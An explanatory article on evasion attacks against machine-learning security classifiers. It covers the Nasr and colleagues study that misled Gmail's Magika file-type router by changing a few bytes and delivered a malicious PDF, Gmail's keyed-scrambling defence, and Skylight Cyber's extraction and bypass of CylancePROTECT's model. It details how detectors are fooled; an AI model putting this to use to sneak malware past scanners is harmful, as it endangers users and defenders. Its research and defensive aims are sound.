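# Evasion attacks on AI classifiers inside larger systems: malware detection, fraud detection and the limits of input-side defences

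## What an evasion attack is and how a pipeline comes to depend on a classifier

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that causes a trained machine-learning model to misclassify it. The attacker changes only the input, such as a program file, a web page or a card payment, and not the model. Evasion is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks.

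Much of the research since then has studied a single model in isolation. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies generally embed their models in larger systems. The usual arrangement is a pipeline, a chain of components in which later ones act on the output of earlier ones. The damage from an evasion attack then depends on both the model's weakness and how the rest of the pipeline uses its output.

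### One attachment in a mail system

Microsoft's guide to its mail filter, Defender for Office 365, lists the checks applied to a message with a malicious document attached. Filters first check the sender's address, domain and authentication. An antivirus engine searches the attachment for known malware, and a separate test identifies the file type from the contents, so a program renamed as a text file still counts as a program. Machine-learning models examine the header, body and links for signs of phishing. The attachment also goes to a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing what a file does when it runs. If the message still reaches the mailbox, a later process can remove it once the filter recognises it as malicious.

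Several of these checks use a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, a document scoring 0.93 counts as malicious and one scoring 0.79 counts as harmless. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

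Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and even a small false positive rate matters when most files are harmless. If a hypothetical service receives a million attachments a day, a thousand of them malicious, a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate stops 950 malicious files and 999 harmless ones. Few operators could lower the threshold much further without blocking too much legitimate mail. The threshold is therefore a compromise, and an attacker only needs to get a malicious file's score below it.

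A downstream component is any later part of the pipeline that uses the classifier's output, often without examining the input. In the mail system, it might be the rule that delivers the message or the scanner that receives the file next. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that models in these systems often acted on the outputs of other models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models behind it processed data outside the range for which they were valid.

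### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's problem

Evasion differs from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself before the model goes into use. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later submits an input that contains it. To poison the training data, an attacker has to reach it, and 71.6% of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed said that outsiders could not. Evasion, however, only requires submitting an input, and a mail service is designed to accept inputs from strangers.

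Let *x* be the original input, *y* its true category and *g* the classifier. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a permitted change δ such that *g*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* and the altered input, called an adversarial example, still works as the attacker intends. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example by the smallest change that alters the model's output.

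To find such a change, an attacker can treat the problem as one of optimisation. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the standard version. For a classifier with two categories, let *h*ₘ(*x*) be the score for "malicious" and *h*ᵦ(*x*) the score for "benign", and define

*f*(*x*) = *h*ₘ(*x*) − *h*ᵦ(*x*).

The classifier labels the file malicious when *f* is above zero and benign when it is below. The attacker searches the permitted changes for the one that makes *f*(*x* + δ) as small as possible, and succeeds once the value drops below zero. A file that scores 0.7 for malicious and 0.3 for benign starts at *f* = 0.4. A change that moves the scores to 0.45 and 0.55 brings *f* to −0.1 and changes the label to benign. A cautious attacker can keep going until *f* is well below zero.

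The changes an attacker is allowed to make depend on the field. Research on images usually allows only very small changes, because a person should still recognise the picture. Malware does not have to be recognisable to a person, and Nasr and colleagues write that a file is still valid malware if it remains malicious after the attacker has modified a thousand bytes. They still count changed bytes to measure how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

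A classifier works on numbers, but an attacker has to deliver a real object, a difficulty that attacks on images largely avoid. Pierazzi and colleagues call the numbers the feature space and the objects the problem space. They write the step between them as a feature mapping φ, which turns an object *z* into a list of numbers *x* = φ(*z*). An attack in feature space may find that a file would pass if three of its numbers were different, but φ can rarely be inverted. Several files may share one list of numbers, and some lists correspond to no file at all. Suppose one of the three numbers records whether a program connects to the internet, and the malware has to connect to steal anything. A version with that number set to zero would be useless to the attacker. For software, the mapping is usually not differentiable either, so the attacker cannot directly work back from the desired change in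 the numbers to a change in the code. A successful attack in feature space is therefore weak evidence of a threat until someone has built a working file.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The attacker usually uses them to calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly and in which direction the score would move if each input number changed slightly. The attacker alters the parts of the input with the greatest effect, recalculates and repeats until the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box access as a strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. They also class adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence in place, as white-box. Outsiders seldom have so much access. In a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues,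 third parties could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it in 4.1% of cases.

A black-box attacker doesn't have the model's parameters and can use at most the ordinary interface. In the same survey, the share of exposed systems rose to 34.6% when the attacker was no longer required to have the model. Many realistic attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture or the features it computes. Researchers call this a grey-box setting.

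In a query attack, the attacker submits an input through the interface, observes the answer, changes the input and tries again. If the interface returns a score, each answer shows how far the last change moved the input towards the threshold, and with enough answers the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the model. If it returns only a label, each answer reveals less, and the attacker has to trace the boundary where the label changes. Even a mail service that publishes no scores allows label-only queries, because a sender can send messages to their own account and see which ones arrive.

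Researchers disagree about how practical this is. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a workshop paper on image classifiers, notes published success rates of over 95% within 1,000 queries but reports that the attacks were less effective in tests on commercial cloud services. Practicality also depends on how many queries a system allows. Of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range used in most of the attack papers that Grosse and colleagues compared. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be within the limits of roughly a quarter of the systems in the sample.

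In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and sends the result to the real system. The attacker can sometimes do this without querying the target beforehand. Models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories, so an input that fools one often fools another. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that links success to the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute. Some attackers build the substitute from the target's answers, while others train several models on similar data and look for a change that fools them all. Keeping a classifier's parameters secret therefore protects it less than it may appear to. Of the surveyed practitioners, 48.1% fine-tune models from third parties, and an attacker can also start from the original model if it is public.

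### Three kinds of dependence

A misclassification that is harmless in one pipeline can do severe damage in another, depending largely on whether the classifier routes inputs to other checks, decides alone, or supplies one score among several.

Pipelines use routing largely to avoid running every scanner on every file. In the mail pipeline that Nasr and colleagues describe, a quick scan looks for signatures of known malware, and a classifier then sends the file to one or more specialised scanners, each of which looks for one type of malware, such as malicious PDFs. Running those scanners on every sample might be "prohibitively expensive", according to *Magika* (2024), the paper on the file-type classifier that Gmail uses for routing. Routing creates what Nasr and colleagues call a "critical dependency" on the classifier. An attacker who gets a PDF labelled as something else does not have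 to defeat the PDF scanner, however good it is, because the file never reaches it. The people who built the routing model may not see it as a security component, since its task is to identify file types, which it can do very well on ordinary files.

When a classifier alone decides whether to allow or block something, an attacker only needs to move its score across the threshold. *Fraud prevention rules*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, describes a default rule, since deprecated, that blocked any payment at the highest risk level. Another rule sends payments at an elevated level to a human reviewer. Under such rules, an attacker who lowers the assessed risk by one level gets a payment reviewed instead of blocked, or approved instead of reviewed. Some systems also reuse a classifier's verdict. When Microsoft's filter detects a malicious attachment, it adds the file's hash, a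 short fingerprint of its contents, to a list that blocks the same file across the whole service. If the filter misses the file, it doesn't add the hash, and other customers lose that protection along with the first recipient.

The third arrangement feeds the score into a wider decision. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection this way. Its early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including query attacks, and deep learning is used mostly at the bottom, on the few events that get that far. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all the layers. The final output depends on several layers and is not immediate, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn what caused a refusal.

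That is an advantage, but a smaller one than the number of layers would suggest. One altered input may mislead several checks at once, and the rule that combines their scores can also be flawed. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the vulnerabilities often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them.

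### Verdicts from outside

Many organisations get the verdict from a cloud service or a vendor. They often receive a label without the evidence behind it or any measure of how close the case was.

In Amazon's cloud storage, for example, a malware scanner can tag each newly uploaded file. AWS's *Monitoring S3 object scans in Malware Protection for S3* lists five possible values, none of them a score: no threats found, threats found, unsupported, access denied and failed. AWS's *Using tag-based access control (TBAC) with Malware Protection for S3* provides a sample policy that prevents users from reading a file unless it is tagged "no threats found". The policy does not examine the file's contents. Because access depends only on the tag, the policy also sensibly restricts who may write it.

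The sample policy does handle one kind of uncertainty well. A password-protected file that the scanner could not open gets the value "unsupported", and the policy blocks access to it. A rule that blocked only files with the value for "threats found" would let that file through. If a scanner works by score and threshold, neither rule can separate a file that narrowly passed from one that raised no suspicion, because both carry the same label. The receiving system therefore has no grounds for sending the doubtful file to a second check. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could pass its uncertain cases to human experts because its operator knew which pages were near the decision boundary.

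Some vendors supply a score as well as a label. For card authorisations, Stripe returns a score from 0 to 99 and a label of "normal" or "high", and suggests that customers test both against their own records. Its example is a business that finds authorisations with a "normal" label and a score above 20 particularly risky, and so blocks them. A rule based only on the label would approve them all. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* adds a page of "risk insights" explaining why a payment received its score. These details help a human reviewer more than an automatic rule, and they describe the evidence as the model weighed it, which an evasion attack distorts.

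An organisation that runs an open-source model on its own machines can see the full scores and set its own threshold. But an attacker can download the same parameters, see the same scores and prepare a white-box attack in private, with no query limit and no log for the defender to inspect.

### A routing calculation

A small calculation gives a sense of how much a pipeline can lose through its router. The numbers are invented. A specialist scanner catches 95% of the malware that reaches it. A wrong scanner, built for some other file type, catches 20%. If *m* is the share of malicious files that the router sends to the wrong scanner, the detection rate of the pipeline is

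*D* = (1 − *m*) × 0.95 + *m* × 0.20.

In ordinary use, the router misdirects 3% of malicious files. The specialist catches 95% of the malicious files it receives and the wrong scanner catches 20%, so the pipeline catches 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 92.75%. If an attacker learns to alter files so that the router misdirects 90% of them, the pipeline catches only 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27.5%. Out of every thousand malicious files, 725 get through, compared with 72 or 73 before. The scanners haven't changed, so testing either one on its own would give the same result as before.

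Under the same formula, raising the specialist's detection rate from 95% to 99% lifts the overall rate under attack only from 27.5% to 27.9%, because so few files reach it. Halving the attacker's success at misrouting, from 90% to 45%, raises the overall rate to about 61%. These figures assume that the alterations affect only the router and leave both scanners' detection rates unchanged, which a real defender would have to check.

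The loss might not show in the operator's statistics either. The 27.5% detection rate applies only to the attacker's files, and the router still errs on 3% of everyone else's malware. If the altered files make up one in a hundred malicious attachments, detection across the whole service falls from 92.8% to 92.1%.

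## Gmail's file-type classifier: sending malware to the wrong scanner

The calculation above used invented rates, but Gmail has a router of this kind, a file-type classifier called Magika. Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind measured how easily an attacker could mislead it. They got a malicious file delivered through Gmail, then tested six defences. Gmail adopted the last of them.

### Three stages of scanning

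Routing is the second of Gmail's three stages, between the quick signature scan and the specialised scanners. Magika identifies file types alongside some older tools. Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past the signature scan with a file nobody has used before. This is plausible, because 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, according to *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a talk by Bursztein, one of the study's co-authors.

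By Bursztein's count, Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, or about half a million a second on average. Magika takes about six milliseconds per file on one processor, according to the *Magika* paper. Magika's developers estimate that several million files a day now reach the Microsoft Office malware scanners when older type detection would not have sent them there. Gmail also uses the file type to enforce its ban on executable attachments, so a wrong label can affect whether an attachment is blocked as well as which scanner checks it.

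Bursztein's figures show roughly how much detection might be lost if files were misrouted. Of the malicious Office documents that Gmail caught in 2021, only its AI document scanner detected 36%, only other scanners detected 11.7%, and both detected 52.2%. If none had reached the AI scanner, the others would still have caught about 64%, provided they received the files. That is a much smaller loss than in the invented example, where the wrong scanner caught only 20%. Gmail also combines the scanners' results in a decision engine and runs some attachments in sandboxes, so a misrouted file may still face other checks.

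### The 1,536 bytes that Magika reads

Older file-type tools rely on handwritten signatures, often for the first few bytes of a file. They work well on formats with a fixed header and poorly on text. In one example from the *Magika* paper, a widely used tool recognised a line of JavaScript only when the line had no spaces around the equals sign. Magika's developers trained a neural network on 24 million files of 113 types. On a test set of 1.2 million files, its average F1 score was 99%. (A type's F1 score combines the share of its files that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that type that are correct.) The best older tool scored 88% on the types it supported.

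Magika reads only part of a file. It strips blank space from both ends, then takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end. The network receives these 1,536 bytes and returns a probability for every file type. Each type has its own threshold, which the developers set so that about 99% of accepted labels would be correct. Magika accepts the most probable type that passes its threshold. If none passes, it returns a generic label for text or for unknown data.

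Because the input has a fixed size, Magika classifies a large video almost as quickly as a short script. Nothing outside the three segments affects the label, so an attacker needs to change only bytes within them.

Magika's developers warned in their paper that an attacker could use the published model to find small changes that produce a wrong label, although they suggested that automating this without breaking the file might be difficult. Gmail still added Magika to its existing type detectors because the model was more accurate on many important file types. According to Nasr and colleagues, Gmail then depended on the model being robust for those types, although nobody had designed it to be.

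### How the attack chooses which bytes to change

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones. Nasr and colleagues suspected this, and when they sent several samples through Gmail, the results were consistent with the public model. An attacker could therefore mount a white-box attack.

The method adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues developed to find text that manipulates language models. Like other white-box attacks, it uses the gradient to find the positions in the input that have the greatest effect. Here the effect is on the loss, a number that is low when the model confidently gives the correct label and high when it favours a wrong one. At each step, the program tries different bytes at those positions, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the highest loss.

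The gradient is only a guide because it describes the effect of a very small change, while a byte can only change by whole numbers. The program therefore has to test candidates. Testing more of them at each step made the attack more effective, but the gains levelled off at about 8,000.

An attacker targeting Magika mostly avoids the problem of turning a change in feature space into a real object, because the model's inputs are the file's own bytes, which the attacker can edit directly. The edited file must still be usable. The operating system must recognise its type, usually from a few bytes at the start, or it may not open the file with the right application. The application must then be able to read the file, and many formats contain sizes, pointers or checksums that have to match the rest of the file.

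Nasr and colleagues therefore restricted the search to "blind spots", bytes that can change without affecting what the file does, typically those in comments and descriptive names. The number of these bytes varies by format, but for most common binary formats the researchers could make more than 1,000 available within the first 2,048 bytes.

### Five bytes and thirteen bytes

The researchers used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika then supported. In the first experiment, they did not require altered files to still open. Changing about five bytes, roughly 0.3% of what Magika reads, was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the files, and over half needed fewer than three changed bytes. Because some of the altered files may have been unusable, this result shows only the weakness of the network in isolation.

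The second experiment kept the files valid and covered seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux executables, PNG images and JavaScript. The attack eventually succeeded on every format, and 13 changed bytes were enough for a 90% success rate. Office files needed the most changes. Since the study used the same 1,130 files throughout, this result presumably comes from ten files per format, or seventy in all. The increase from five bytes to 13 also reflects the different mix of file types, so it's only a rough measure of how much harder the attack becomes when the file has to work. Both numbers are far below the 1,000 or more bytes that an attacker can often change.

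The study's abstract describes the second result as changing 13 bytes "of a malware sample", but most of the test files were probably harmless. They came from Magika's test set, which excluded any file from the scanning service VirusTotal that an antivirus engine had flagged. Magika identifies a file's type and does not look for malicious behaviour, which limits how much this matters. Still, real malware often uses obfuscation, which could make the attack easier or harder. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones Nasr and colleagues checked to confirm that malicious functions survived.

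The 90% figure counts wrong labels, some of which may not help the attacker. If Magika labels a Word document as an Excel spreadsheet, for instance, Gmail may well send it to the same Office scanner. The share of files sent to the wrong scanner, *m* in the previous section's formula, could therefore be lower than 90% for the same attack. An attacker could respond by aiming for the label of a very different file type, which might take a few more bytes.

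### The test on Gmail

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a wrong label could get malware delivered through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission and between accounts they controlled. Some of Gmail's checks did not depend on Magika. The upload page refused a file with the extension of a Windows program, and a malicious PDF with its normal extension appeared to go to the PDF scanner whatever label Magika gave it. The attack could therefore work only on a file whose name did not reveal its type.

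The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had not detected, removed its extension and altered it so that older file-type tools would misidentify it. They then changed the bytes needed to mislead Magika as well, and Gmail delivered the message with the file attached.

This was a proof of concept with one file, so it does not establish a success rate for the whole pipeline. The 90% figure covers only Magika. The recipient also has to open the attachment, which is less likely without the usual extension. The file opened correctly in the PDF viewer of one version of Ubuntu Linux, which recognises files differently from Gmail. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

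The study reports no control for the change to Magika's label. A control could have used the same PDF, again without its extension and disguised from the older tools, but without the byte changes that mislead Magika. If Gmail had blocked that version and delivered the other, that would have shown that misleading Magika was necessary. Without this comparison, the missing extension and the older tools' mistakes might have been enough to misroute the file. Gmail's PDF scanner might also have missed this file, as the antivirus products did.

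The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can be delivered through Gmail, but it does not show how much Magika contributed. Gmail changed its production model, which suggests that its engineers, who know how the routing works, took the weakness seriously.

### Deploying a different model from the public one

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to mislead that it would no longer be the weakest part of the pipeline. They did not try to make it immune to adversarial examples, which a decade of research had failed to do for any model. The obvious first step was to stop using the published parameters in Gmail, which would force attackers to rely on a transfer attack.

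In these experiments the attacker knows Magika's architecture and training method and can collect similar training data, but does not have the deployed model. The researchers gathered about 20 million files to train substitute models. They generally assumed the attacker also knew which defence was in use, but not its secret values.

The simplest defence is to retrain the same model with a new random seed. Training starts from random parameters and presents the files in random order, so a second run produces a model with similar accuracy but different parameters. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples built on one such model fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for the white-box attack.

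That advantage shrank as the attacker trained more substitutes, and with enough of them the transfer attack came close to the white-box one. A change that fools many substitutes at once is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model and more likely to exploit something they all learned from the data, which the deployed model has probably learned too.

The second defence was to give the deployed model a different architecture by changing the number and size of its layers. An attacker with a single substitute model then had to change more bytes. Training substitutes with a variety of architectures again made the attack more successful, although Nasr and colleagues note that this could not guarantee success against a defender with plenty of computing power.

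In the third defence, the deployed model still read three segments totalling 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public model's. Some of the attacker's changes would then fall outside the segments, and others would appear in unexpected places within them. Attacks developed on a single substitute model succeeded much less often as a result. But the attacker can train substitutes on many possible positions, and with up to 4,096 of them the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could also submit test files and see how the model classified them could narrow down the positions and train fewer substitutes.

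These three defences reduce accuracy on ordinary files only slightly. They mainly make the attacker spend more on computing. Magika's developers needed almost seven days to train their model on one high-end consumer graphics card, going through the data 30 times. At that rate, a rough estimate is that 512 substitutes would take nearly ten years on one card. But Magika was already very accurate after the first few passes, and a single pass takes about five and a half hours. If one pass were enough for a useful substitute, 512 of them would take about four months on one card, or three days on forty, which would deter many criminals but not a well-funded group.

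### Changing how the models are trained

The fourth defence was adversarial training, which adds altered files with their correct labels to the training data. The researchers attacked the public model during training, allowed changes of 5, 10 or 15 bytes, and trained the private model to classify both the original and altered files correctly.

The private model resisted changes up to the size used in adversarial training, but larger changes succeeded almost every time. Training against larger changes also reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% without adversarial training to 97% when the training covered ten-byte changes and below 90% at 15 bytes. For a service with 300 billion attachments a week, a drop of two percentage points would mean six billion more wrong labels a week. The real number could be quite different, because the test set gives every file type equal weight and Gmail's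 traffic does not. Nasr and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy too great for such limited protection, and an attacker could apply the same training to the substitute models.

The fifth defence, from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022), changes the public model instead. The paper examines companies that keep one model on a server and publish a smaller version for phones. Publishing the smaller model made the one on the server considerably easier to attack. Attacks transfer well when the gradients of the two models point in similar directions, because a change that misleads one then tends to mislead the other. The defence, called "similarity unpairing", fine-tunes the public model before release so that its gradients differ from those of the private model.

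Nasr and colleagues trained the public version of Magika to minimise

*L* = *L*ₓₑ + λ*C*ₛ.

The first term, *L*ₓₑ, measures the public model's errors on the normal task. The second, *C*ₛ, measures how closely the public model's gradients align with the private model's on the same file. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training pushes the public model to classify files correctly in a way that gives an attacker less useful information about the private model.

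Unpairing hardly affected accuracy, and it weakened attacks that used only the public model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had left open whether a stronger black-box attack could overcome it. Nasr and colleagues found one by reusing the approach that had worked before. The attacker applies the unpairing procedure to the public model to create several variants, then looks for a change that fools them all. With more variants, the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate fell sharply.

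### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Gmail adopted a defence that combines the two ideas that had shown some promise: preparing the input in a secret way and deploying a model that responds differently from the public one. The defence scrambles the bytes with part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, before they reach the network.

AES uses a secret key to substitute, rearrange and mix the bytes in each 16-byte block over a series of rounds. The full cipher has at least ten rounds, and its output looks random to anyone without the key. A classifier could learn very little from such output, so Gmail uses only one round. The system divides Magika's 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks, scrambles each one with the same key and passes the result to the network. From the start of training, the network learns to recognise file types from scrambled bytes.

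This is possible because one round leaves some of the structure in place. In standard AES, a single round spreads a change in one byte over only four of the block's 16 bytes. The system also scrambles each block separately, so identical blocks give identical results. If many files of one type start with the same 16 bytes, their scrambled versions share a first block too. The researchers also tried a mode of AES in which each block affects the next, which lowered accuracy much more. Adding rounds also lowered accuracy. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

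The key makes it difficult to build a good substitute. An attacker can copy the architecture, the training method and the scrambling procedure, but has to train the substitute with a different key. Bytes chosen to push the substitute towards a wrong label become different values when scrambled with Gmail's key, so they may push Gmail's model in another direction or have no effect. Training more substitutes helps less than it did with the secret segment positions. A segment can start in a limited number of places, but an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, and even thousands of substitutes cover almost none of them.

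One round of AES is weak encryption, because anyone with a few samples of its input and output could work out the key. The defence therefore relies on the attacker never getting the scrambled bytes, and an outsider can only observe what Gmail does with the file.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key and seed. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary classification errors on heavily altered files rather than attacks that transferred from the substitutes.

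The drop from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes overstates the effect of the scrambling itself, because the first figure is for an attacker who has the deployed model's parameters and the second is for one who does not. Retraining the model alone had already cut the success rate to 35% at ten bytes for an attacker with one substitute. The scrambling helped mainly against attackers with many substitutes, who had overcome the other ways of keeping the deployed model different from the public one.

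Earlier research on keyed defences for image classifiers has had mixed results. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled images with a key for much the same reason, to deny the attacker correct gradients. It reported that the defence withstood attackers who guessed at keys, including an attack that used 30 of them. According to *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024), attacks transfer less between models with different keys, even when the models share an architecture. However, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) cites a later study that found earlier keyed defences still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Gmail's defence uses a different cipher for a different task, so it may not share that weakness, but the earlier findings are a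 reason not to treat one round of tests by its own designers as conclusive.

Nasr and colleagues are unsure how well the method would work on other problems. They suspect it works here because file types differ so strongly that the differences remain after scrambling. A classifier for a task that depends on subtler patterns might lose too much accuracy.

### Attacks that remain possible

An attacker who obtains the key and the deployed model has white-box access again. An employee could leak them, or an intruder could steal them. To replace a stolen key, Google would have to train a new model, because the current one was trained on files scrambled with the old key.

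Query attacks, which need neither the key nor gradients, also remain possible. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the target directly succeeds more often than relying on transfer, and that a large enough black-box search could defeat the defence.

A query attack on Gmail would be slow. A sender mostly learns only whether the message arrived, and a refusal might come from Magika, another file-type tool, a scanner or a rule about extensions. Each attempt also requires sending a suspicious attachment, which gives Gmail a chance to notice a pattern. The study includes no estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need under these conditions, so it is hard to judge how much protection they provide.

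The 50-byte limit also weakens the evidence, because an attacker can change more bytes than that, and many formats leave room for 1,000 changes or more. Nasr and colleagues found that the defended model could still fail when they changed a large number of bytes, even at random. They acknowledge that the number of changed bytes does not fully represent the effort an attacker would need. Their results support the claim that an attacker has to make larger changes than before, but larger changes may take a real attacker little extra effort, since malware authors routinely rewrite or encrypt most of a file.

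### Publishing a production model

Google made the original attack much easier by publishing Magika. Without the model's parameters, an attacker would have had to train substitute models or send Gmail many files. Nasr and colleagues accept this but still favour openness, arguing that public models let outside researchers study real systems and help improve their defences.

An earlier exchange supports them. In July 2024, a user named lebr0nli reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with a score of 1.0 (*TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples*, 2024). A maintainer replied that a newer model classified the file correctly and proposed adding the file to the project's tests. The maintainer also warned that fully protecting Magika from such attacks was "likely an impossible task". Google learned of the weakness from a public report. If the model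 had been private, a criminal might have found the weakness first, though with more effort.

The Gmail study gives only limited support to the case for openness, because it did not depend on Magika being public. Magika's own developers co-wrote the study, and Google could have given the team the parameters of a private model. Publishing the model is useful because it allows work by people like lebr0nli, who have no such access. Nasr and colleagues also withheld their attack code to keep criminals from using it, but offered it to universities on request.

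Their compromise is to publish one model and deploy another. They conclude that if the private version has a defence like theirs, the public version gives an attacker no advantage. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments, which tested particular transfer attacks. The public version also still reveals the architecture and the kind of data that Google considers useful. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin are more cautious and recommend publishing a related model only if security is not a concern or the developer has taken steps to reduce the added vulnerability.

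The compromise protects Gmail more than it protects other users of Magika. Anyone who uses the public version to route files is relying on a model whose parameters attackers can also obtain, as Gmail was before the fix. There may be many such users. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported over a million downloads a month, though many of those will be for uses where nobody is trying to deceive the model.

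The public model has changed since the experiments. Version 1.0, released in November 2025, recognises more than 200 file types. According to a third-party port of *Magika* to the programming language Elixir, a recent model reads the first and last 1,024 bytes of a file, with no middle segment. An attacker would have to recalculate the changes for this model, but its parameters are public too, so the same white-box method applies. The figures of five and 13 bytes come from the older version.

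None of the later announcements claims that the public model has become harder to mislead. Google's *Releases* lists changes to packaging and compatibility for the February 2026 version, and Google's *Magika Python Package*, which covers the May 2026 version, mentions accuracy and speed but not resistance to attack. No independent test of Gmail's keyed version appears to have been published, and one would be difficult without Google's help because the model and key are secret.

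Nasr and colleagues say they have released the code for their defence alongside Magika, but a company can't get the same protection just by installing it. The company would have to choose its own key and train its own model, and Google has not released the training data. The researchers offer help with collecting similar files instead.

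## CylancePROTECT in 2019: harmless text that changed an antivirus verdict

Gmail's classifier only chose which scanner would examine a file, but CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product for office computers, used a neural network to decide whether a program was safe to run. In July 2019, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* reported that adding text from a popular game to a malicious program usually made CylancePROTECT classify the program as harmless.

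BlackBerry had bought Cylance earlier in 2019 for $1.4 billion. Traditional antivirus products depend on signatures that the vendor must keep updating. Cylance's selling point was a model that could recognise new malware without frequent updates. The product also had signatures and handwritten rules, but the AI took precedence, as Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, explained in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

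Skylight is a small security firm in Sydney. Its chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week. Ashkenazy and a colleague, Shahar Zini, chose Cylance because it was well known, relied heavily on AI and was easy to download. Neither considered himself a machine learning expert.

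### How the product scored a program

CylancePROTECT ran on customers' computers, so Cylance had to ship the model to them. The model file was encrypted, but the product had to decrypt it to use it, and the researchers worked out how it did so. They also found a way to run the scoring code by itself on any file. This gave them white-box access and unlimited private tests. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can get this kind of access.

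Scoring began with a parser, which extracted properties from the program file, including the number and names of its sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program), whether its checksum was correct, and how many functions it imported for injecting code into other programs. The engine then compared these properties with stored values. For example, it checked the date recorded in the file against 3,523 date ranges. Each match raised or lowered one or more numbers in a list. The network calculated its score only from the finished list of 7,000 numbers, which were the model's features.

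If *x* is that list, the network that Skylight Cyber described computes

*s* = *a*₃(*C* *a*₂(*B* *a*₁(*A* *x*))).

The matrix *A* combines the 7,000 features into 256 numbers, *B* combines those into another 256, and *C* reduces them to a single score. The functions *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are activation functions, which let a network represent more than a weighted sum. The score runs from −1 for the most malicious files to +1 for the most harmless, and the product's log showed it multiplied by 1,000. This is a small, ordinary neural network with fewer than two million weights, although the researchers took the matrices for an approximation of one.

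Permeh told Vice that the engine examined four million features. The researchers suspected Cylance had started with a much longer list and kept the 7,000 most useful, which could explain the difference.

### Regions that override the score

A separate mechanism could then override the network's score. It used what Cylance called centroids, which Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, describe in a patent assigned to the company. Any boundary between malicious and harmless files leaves some files on the wrong side. If a group of similar harmless files falls on the malicious side, the system can draw a region around them and treat everything inside it as harmless. The region has a centre *c*, which can be the average of the group's features, and a radius *r*. A file with features *x* is inside the region if

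√Σ(*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² ≤ *r*.

Other regions mark malware that the model would have accepted. The patent describes ways to keep the exceptions narrow, such as rejecting any group that contains known malware and splitting a region that is too large. The vendor can send out new regions without retraining the network.

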